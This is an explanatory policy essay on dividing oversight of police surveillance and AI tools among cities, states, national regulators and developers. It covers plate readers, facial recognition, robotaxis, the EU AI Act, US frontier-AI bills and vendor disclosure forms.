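A city cannot license the federal government's cameras. In *United States v. Tuggle*, a case San Francisco's auditors cite, federal agents without a warrant watched a suspect's home for 18 months through cameras on nearby utility poles. A court allowed this in 2021, although the judges expressed unease about what such surveillance could become. A local surveillance ordinance would not have applied, because the agents did not work for a city.

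A city can decline to help federal agencies. The Supreme Court has held that Congress can't order local officers to carry out a federal programme, so a council can forbid its police to run searches for immigration agents. But the city can't ignore a valid court order for records it holds, so the most reliable protection is to delete records such as plate readings early, before anyone can subpoena them. A council also has to decide whether its rules apply to officers who join a federal task force. San Diego exempted them, so local staff could use technology that the council had never reviewed.

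Neighbouring cities create a similar problem on a smaller scale. A commuter who lives in a city without plate readers may pass dozens on the way to work, and police at home can ask a colleague across the boundary to look up the car. A well-drafted definition of surveillance technology can cover these requests. According to Wray (2020), in *San Diego City Council backs surveillance technology ordinances*, the ordinance that the council backed in 2020 counted the recordings, data and reports that a technology produces as surveillance technology. Under that wording, police who regularly use a neighbour's search results need approval, as they would if they bought the cameras, although the neighbouring city can still record the commuter.

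### Shops, doorbells and shared camera feeds

Surveillance ordinances regulate city departments, so a supermarket can usually install software that a police force would need a council vote to use. Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020, when its council unanimously passed two ordinances on facial recognition, one for city departments and one for private companies.

The second ban applies in places of public accommodation, such as shops, restaurants and hotels, but not in private homes or clubs. It allows people to unlock their own phones with their faces and lets companies use facial recognition where a law requires it. Anyone a business scans unlawfully can sue for at least $1,000 for each day of the violation. The right to sue matters because a city has few inspectors who could tell from the shop floor what a camera's software is doing. But customers can't tell either, so the right helps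 only those who find out. The ban also covers only facial recognition, so a shop may still use cameras to track customers by their clothing.

Police can use private cameras for surveillance. San Francisco's police worked with private businesses to watch the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 without the Board of Supervisors' approval, although the city's surveillance ordinance was already in force. Restore the Fourth reports that activists later won a resolution requiring certain business districts to disclose their surveillance technology and police to seek approval before using it. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the prospect of an ordinance ended a planned police partnership with Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company.

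A city has much more power over the police officer who watches a feed than over the shop that provides it. It can require an incident number, as Berkeley does, and forbid permanent live connections. But it can't easily stop a shopkeeper from voluntarily giving police a recording after a robbery, and few residents would want it to.

### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis use AI to drive on public streets and film everything around them, but cities don't license them. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or deploy driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission issues permits to carry passengers. No city could have issued the DMV's November 2026 order, which barred Waymo, the Google sister company that runs robotaxis, from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety (2026), *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles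 from state freeways*). Waymo's cars had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

California's Assembly Bill 1777 lets local police cite the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. It also provides for emergency geofencing, which lets officials mark an area that the cars must leave or avoid (Asperin (2026), in *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*). Another state rule penalises companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). A city that wanted a shorter limit would have to persuade the state. After an incident at a San Diego trolley station, local transport officials asked for more control over how the cars operate (Murga (2026), in *Push for local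 control of driverless vehicles continues*).

Cities in Texas have even less authority. A 2017 state law forbids them to regulate automated driving. A 2025 law made the state's motor vehicle department responsible for authorising commercial driverless service.

States have a good reason to control how robotaxis drive, since a robotaxi may cross several cities in one trip and could hardly follow different driving rules in each. The argument is much weaker for the video the cars record. San Francisco's ordinance requires a department to have an approved policy before it uses data from technology someone else owns. A city could apply a similar rule to robotaxi footage without affecting the state's power over the car.

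### Equipment that arrives without a purchase

A council that relies on its control of the budget can miss equipment that costs the city little or nothing. Federal anti-terrorism grants paid for Seattle's drone, and states now fund local surveillance too. In 2023, the Texas legislature voted unanimously to add a $1 fee to car insurance policies to fight catalytic converter theft. A little-known state agency spent at least $30 million of the money on Flock's plate-reading cameras, including at least 95 grants that helped local police buy and maintain about 2,000 of them (Runnels, 2026, *Lawmakers added $1 to Texans' car insurance policies*). Drivers who paid the fee had no obvious way of knowing that it funded the cameras.

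*Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (Alajaji and Schwartz, 2026) reports that on 28 August 2026, as the Texas Tribune was preparing to publish those findings, Governor Greg Abbott banned state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. Cities can presumably still buy the cameras with their own money, but a council that accepted them because a grant made them free now has to decide whether they are worth the full price.

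Restore the Fourth describes other ways police departments get equipment. The Defense Department's 1033 Program gives them surplus military equipment for the cost of shipping. Police foundations, which are private charities, buy devices and lend them to departments, and some wealthy donors give equipment directly. Groups of police forces, such as the Law Enforcement Councils in Massachusetts, share equipment between towns. Companies can also offer free trials, which produce no invoice to question.

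An ordinance can close most of these routes if it regulates what a department uses and not only what it buys.

| Route | Why the council may never vote | Wording that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal or state grant | The department applies first, and the council later finds it awkward to refuse the money | The council approves the named technology before the department applies |
| Military surplus | The city pays only for shipping | "Acquire" includes receiving equipment free or at reduced cost |
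| Gift or loan from a foundation or donor | The city buys nothing and may not own the device | The law covers gifts, loans and any use of borrowed equipment |
| Pool shared by several forces | No single city made the purchase | City officers need approval to join the pool and to use each technology in it |
| Free trial | There is no contract or payment | A trial counts as use and ends on a fixed date without approval |
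| Private or outside camera feed | The department obtains data but no equipment | Regular access to the data counts as use |

Police may object that this lets the council block gifts, and that a grant deadline can pass while a proposal waits for a hearing. A council can address the deadline problem by voting quickly on the application, provided it still completes the full review before anyone switches the system on. This wording doesn't help if the department fails to disclose a gift, but a yearly inventory listing who paid for each system would at least make an omission easier to prove.

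### One national police force

Dutch cities have far less say over police technology, because the Netherlands has a single national force. The national Code of Criminal Procedure allows police to store the license plates of all cars passing designated cameras for 28 days and sets the conditions under which investigators may consult them. Amsterdam's council can't shorten that period, and it can't end the police's contract with a supplier because the city is not a party to the contract.

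Under the Municipalities Act, a Dutch council can authorise the mayor to install ordinary public-order cameras in particular areas, but the police direct their operation and national law limits storage to four weeks. A Dutch driver therefore has the same basic protection in a village as in Rotterdam. But residents who think 28 days is too long have to persuade parliament, whereas Lynnwood's residents had to persuade only seven council members.

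### Uniform rules or local variation

One argument for uniform rules is that local ordinances protect few people. Only about one American in twenty lives in a place on the ACLU's list. Everyone else depends on state or federal law, or on the restraint of the local police. Rubinstein notes that sceptics also doubt whether most cities have the staff and expertise to regulate privacy. Even San Francisco, one of the richest cities in the country, has struggled to staff its ordinance, so a town of 5,000 is unlikely to be able to audit a plate reader network. Companies would also benefit from uniform rules because they could build one set of safeguards instead of hundreds.

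Legislators have learned much of what they know about these systems from differences among local laws. Seattle tried out a surveillance law in 2013 without waiting for Congress, and other cities improved on it. Rubinstein credits local privacy laws with this kind of experimentation, and with participation and accountability. A single national rule would also give lobbyists a single target, and if it were weak, no city could escape it. In *Local Leadership in the Era of Artificial Intelligence And the Tech Oligarchy*, Ronen, a former San Francisco supervisor, makes the more urgent argument that the Trump administration had removed even limited federal protections, so any regulation of AI had to come from states and cities. That is a reason for cities to try to regulate AI, but it doesn't make them better equipped to do so.

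The two approaches can be combined if the higher law sets a minimum and lets cities go further. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, calls this "floor preemption" and proposes it for state laws that are more protective than the federal one. But it can be hard to decide which rules are more protective. Suppose one city deletes plate data after a day but lets any officer search it, while another keeps it for three weeks and requires a warrant. Reasonable people could disagree about which protects drivers better. A legislature can avoid much of this disagreement by setting separate minimums for retention, access and sharing, each of which a city must meet and may exceed.

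Setting a statewide minimum that cities can exceed works better for license plate readers than for robotaxis. If police in one city delete plate data sooner than police in the next, both systems still work, but a robotaxi driving through both cities needs consistent driving rules. States could keep those rules uniform and still let cities choose where robotaxis pick up passengers and which streets they must avoid during a parade or a fire.

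## Dividing the work with national regulators and AI developers

Cities and states can set rules for how police use a camera, but only the company that makes the camera's software can fix a fault in it. A national regulator can ban a use nationwide or order a product off the market.

### Six failures

| Failure | Who can see it | Who can stop it, and how fast | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
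| A false match | The officer and the person stopped; measuring the error rate takes a test | The officer, within minutes, by checking the match | Usually the city |
| An officer's misuse | An auditor with the search log | The police department, by closing the account the same day | The officer, and the city where residents can sue |
| Data passed to an outside agency | Whoever reads the log of outside searches | The police or the vendor, within minutes of noticing; nobody can recall copies | City and vendor often blame each other |
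| A function added by update | The vendor, and the city if it checks | The vendor, in every city at once; the city, if it has a switch or can leave the contract | Depends on the contract |
| A flaw in a model that many cities use | The developer or a national tester | The developer, once it has a corrected version; a city can only stop its own use | Often nobody, unless someone can prove the flaw |
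| A dangerous capability in a general-purpose model | The developer, before release | The developer, by holding the model back; a government, if it has the power | Unsettled in the United States |

In most of these cases, noticing the failure takes much longer than stopping it. Mountain View's police switched off statewide sharing when they found the setting, but it had been on for 17 months. A national regulator probably would not have found it sooner, because the evidence was in the city's own logs.

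The city also tends to pay for a false match. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after facial recognition software wrongly matched his old licence photograph to a shop's video. Police could have prevented the arrest by checking where Williams was at the time. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition result alone. That rule protects people in Detroit but did not change the software.

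A flaw that many cities share is hard for any one of them to recognise. Suppose a plate reader misreads one state's new plate design and causes one wrongful stop a year in each of 500 cities. Each police department would see a single mistake and probably blame the officer. A national body that received all 500 reports would see the common cause.

Cities can do least about dangerous model capabilities, such as the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the federal debate shifted after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, with its unprecedented cyber capabilities, in April 2026. The White House had spent the previous months dismissing such risks and trying to override state AI safety laws. A city that might be attacked with such a model can patch its traffic signals and disconnect what it doesn't need, but it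 can't examine the model before release.

An injured person usually has to prove who is at fault. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) reviewed 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in fields including criminal justice, housing and employment. Among the resolved cases, challengers who obtained evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and those who obtained none won 1 of 11. Stewart doesn't claim that access causes success, because the 11 cases without evidence are very few, one researcher did all the coding, and strong cases may attract lawyers who can get the evidence. Even with full access to evidence, six cases against online platforms failed because American law shields platforms from that kind of liability.

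Stewart proposes letting people test a system with altered inputs without seeing its code. For example, a driver whom police wrongly stopped could have the software reread the original photograph and then read similar ones. This would help show whether the error was a fluke or part of a pattern.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains some of the most detailed central rules for AI in public places. It forbids police to use live biometric identification there, including facial recognition, except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes.

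Even then, the member state must have passed a law that allows it. A court or an independent authority must also approve each use, with limits on the time, the place and the people sought. In urgent cases, police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. The ban has applied since February 2025, although it does not bind Denmark and binds Ireland only in part.

The Act's strictest rule on public places doesn't cover licence plate readers, because a plate is not a biometric feature. American councils argued about these readers more than any other technology in 2026.

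The Act treats biometric identification that it doesn't ban as high-risk, including searches of recorded footage. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, and design the systems to keep logs and allow human oversight. Two people must confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, though national law can exempt the police. That check might have helped Williams, as long as the second person didn't simply trust the first.

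These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The compliance company Secure Privacy lists biometric identification among the stand-alone systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also ban some further kinds of AI and give the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

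The EU delayed the duties partly so that companies would first have technical standards to follow. That is a fair reason, but police can keep buying high-risk systems in the meantime. A city or police force could write the same duties into its contracts now.

The Act also sets up an EU database in which makers register their high-risk systems and public bodies register their use of them. Registration is compulsory, whereas the Dutch national register is still voluntary. But entries on police, migration and border systems go into a section that only the authorities can read, so residents can't look up the biometric systems that police use in their streets.

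### National tests of facial recognition

The United States has no comparable law, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, runs a national programme that tests developers' facial recognition software on its own collections of photographs. In 2019 Patrick Grother and colleagues at NIST published results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers, tested on about 18 million photographs. When checking whether two pictures showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Results varied widely between algorithms, and in database searches the most accurate ones were also among the fairest.

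NIST's test is larger than any city could assemble, and any city can use the results to reject a bad product. But developers choose whether to submit their software, and NIST tests it in a laboratory rather than on a dark street in the rain. There appears to be no equivalent federal test for plate readers, so a council considering them has to rely on the vendor's figures or pay for its own test.

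A British test shows that the settings police choose can also affect whether facial recognition treats ethnic groups equally. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested live facial recognition software that the London and South Wales forces used. The software scores each comparison, and the police set the threshold above which it raises an alert. At the threshold the forces normally used, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups. At lower thresholds, Black people were more likely to set off false alerts.

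The length of the watchlist mattered too. About one passer-by in 6,000 caused a false alert when the list had 10,000 faces, and about one in 60,000 when it had 1,000. If 60,000 people walk through a shopping district on a Saturday, the longer list would produce about ten false alerts and the shorter list about one. A national test can measure these rates, but somebody still has to check which threshold and watchlist the local police use.

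### Three bills on frontier AI

As of 4 December 2026, three major proposals before Congress would regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

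The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The sponsors also want civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

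The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models.

The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original July version would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's November revision made the federal rules a minimum instead.

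The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider that far too long, given the pace of AI development. A regulator needs time to hire people who can test such models, but a company could release several generations of them in the meantime.

The bills would do little about the plate-reading cameras in these local disputes, because their software is not a frontier model. They would help a city more with the general-purpose assistants its staff use, and with the risk of someone using a powerful model to attack it. The SAFE AI Act would also make frontier developers report incidents, a duty that would suit camera companies too. If a similar duty had applied to Flock, Mountain View might have learned about the faults in data sharing from a regulator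 instead of from its own late audit.

### What developers can do, and a test of their rules

A developer can test a model before anyone relies on it and withhold it if it fails. It can also set rules for customers. In June 2020 Amazon barred police from using its facial recognition software for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. A legislature would probably have taken longer to reach as many police departments. But departments could still buy from other companies, and Amazon can lift its ban without outside approval.

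A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested how much force such rules have. Anthropic signed a contract with the department in 2024 and renewed it in 2025. ASIS International's *Legal Report* says the contract ruled out using Anthropic's technology for domestic mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that in 2026 the department sought to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic kept its two limits, the department labelled it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

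On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI use, according to Fortune (2026). Axios expected the government to appeal, and Anthropic was still fighting a second designation under a different statute.

The company kept to the rules, and a court blocked the punishment. But a ruling against punishment doesn't oblige the government to accept a supplier's terms, and a customer that dislikes them can look for a competitor with looser ones. The case also took months of litigation, which Anthropic could afford but a small company that sells video analytics to police probably couldn't. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026).

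The wording would also matter if a city were the customer. A ban on "mass surveillance" would clearly rule out some projects, but a police department could argue that searching a month of license plate records for one stolen car is an ordinary investigation.

A developer may also be unable to enforce its rules after delivery. An Anthropic executive testified that the Pentagon's copy of Claude ran on an isolated system, which the company could not reach, switch off or update on its own. Developers of models that anyone can download have a similar problem, since they can't recall the copies. A developer can withdraw a model everywhere at once only if every copy runs on computers the developer controls.

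In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) presents this as protection against catastrophic harm. In the Anthropic case, though, the government's lawyers had argued that a supplier able to interfere with military systems was a danger. Both concerns are reasonable, and cities face them on a smaller scale. If a city's emergency dispatch depends on a company's model, a shutdown that protects the public elsewhere could leave callers waiting, so the city needs a way to run dispatch without the model.

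### How cities pool their expertise and buying power

Most cities are too small to test AI products themselves or to impose terms on a large company. Dedyaev argues that local governments often rely on informal and inconsistent ways of holding AI systems to account because they lack capacity. One remedy is for cities to work together, asking the same questions and demanding the same terms.

San José began such an effort after vendors hesitated to tell its staff about privacy and data use. City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* recounts that staff in other governments had the same concerns, and about 50 agencies met in November 2023. The resulting GovAI Coalition published its first templates in March 2024. In an article co-written by a San José employee, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) considered two of them, the AI FactSheet and the standard contract clauses, critical to reforming AI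 purchases. The coalition has since grown to more than 600 public organisations.

Vendors fill in the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, which has 23 open-ended questions about matters such as training data, performance and intended use. They are also asked to describe all configuration options and default settings. Mountain View would have learned about both sharing settings from a full answer before the first camera went live.

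But many answers are far from full. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale.

| Subject | What the 39 FactSheets contained |
|---|---|
| Intended use and its limits | 16 got the top score |
| Training data | 22 got the lowest score, meaning little or no relevant information |
| Performance | 21 reported no results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance |

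One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Another had trained its system on "tens of thousands of images" but did not identify them. None of the reported results came from a publicly available dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products. The vendors filled in the form, but most left out the facts a buyer would need to judge accuracy or bias.

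Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed 19 vendors and officials to find out why. The coalition publishes many completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertising and have little reason to disclose weaknesses. Vendors also worry about competitors and legal risk. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete. Some officials didn't want technical detail, and one cared only about how a product solves the problem.

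The researchers worked closely with the coalition's leaders, which makes their unflattering findings more convincing. They still see value in the FactSheet as a way to start a conversation. One official said that a vendor had answered as well as it could because it trusted the city not to use the answers against it. Relying on that trust might work for a chatbot that explains building permits, but before a city signs a contract for a system that can send armed officers after a car, it needs to know the error rate.

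The Federation of American Scientists wants states to make fact sheets a condition of awarding and renewing contracts. This would give vendors a stronger reason to answer, but Dutch and British experience with registers suggests that mandatory forms are more likely to be completed than to be informative. A better condition would be the result of a named test run by an independent laboratory. If such a test of a license plate reader cost $300,000, for instance, 100 cities could split the cost at $3,000 each.

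No one appears to have published a count of how many vendors have accepted the coalition's contract clauses. This is a serious gap because the clauses bind vendors, unlike fact sheets, which mostly just describe their products. Berkeley's dispute over Flock's late addition to a shared contract showed that buying together doesn't guarantee scrutiny either.

### Where the usual division breaks down

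People often make cities responsible for harms that depend on how and where a system is used, and leave defects in models to regulators and developers. This is mostly sensible, because a city knows which park has a camera and who searches its footage but can't retrain a model.

The strongest counterexample is Essex Police, which paused live facial recognition in March 2026 after its own study found that the system performed differently for Black people. The local force found a serious problem in how the software worked and acted without waiting for a national regulator or the developer. Similarly, one resident's records request in Pflugerville drew public attention to a bug in Flock's national search. The British laboratory's results help explain why local testing finds such problems, since the threshold, the watchlist and the crowd all affect the errors.

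But Essex could not correct the software, and its pause did not bind any other force. So while a city shouldn't leave defects to others, it also needs somebody to send its findings to. A national body that collected local test results could warn every other user and press the developer to fix the software.

People also object that central rules are too coarse for local conditions. Florida's order to remove plate readers from state highways supports this objection, because it applied equally to towns that had misused them and towns that hadn't. The European Act's distinction between faces and plates also supports it, because a dense network of plate readers can follow a driver around a city without recognising anyone's face.

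The same Act provides the best evidence against the objection. Its rule on live facial recognition applies across most of the EU, but police need approval for each search, limited to a particular time and place. That is more precise than many American use policies, which authorise a system across a whole city for years. The rule also applies in towns whose councils have never discussed facial recognition.

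A judge, though, sees a police request about a suspect or a missing child. District residents aren't there to explain that officers have searched the same square every weekend since spring, or to ask for the cameras to go somewhere else. A national law could require the police to send the local council a list of approved searches afterwards, with names removed, so that the council could raise both points before the next search.
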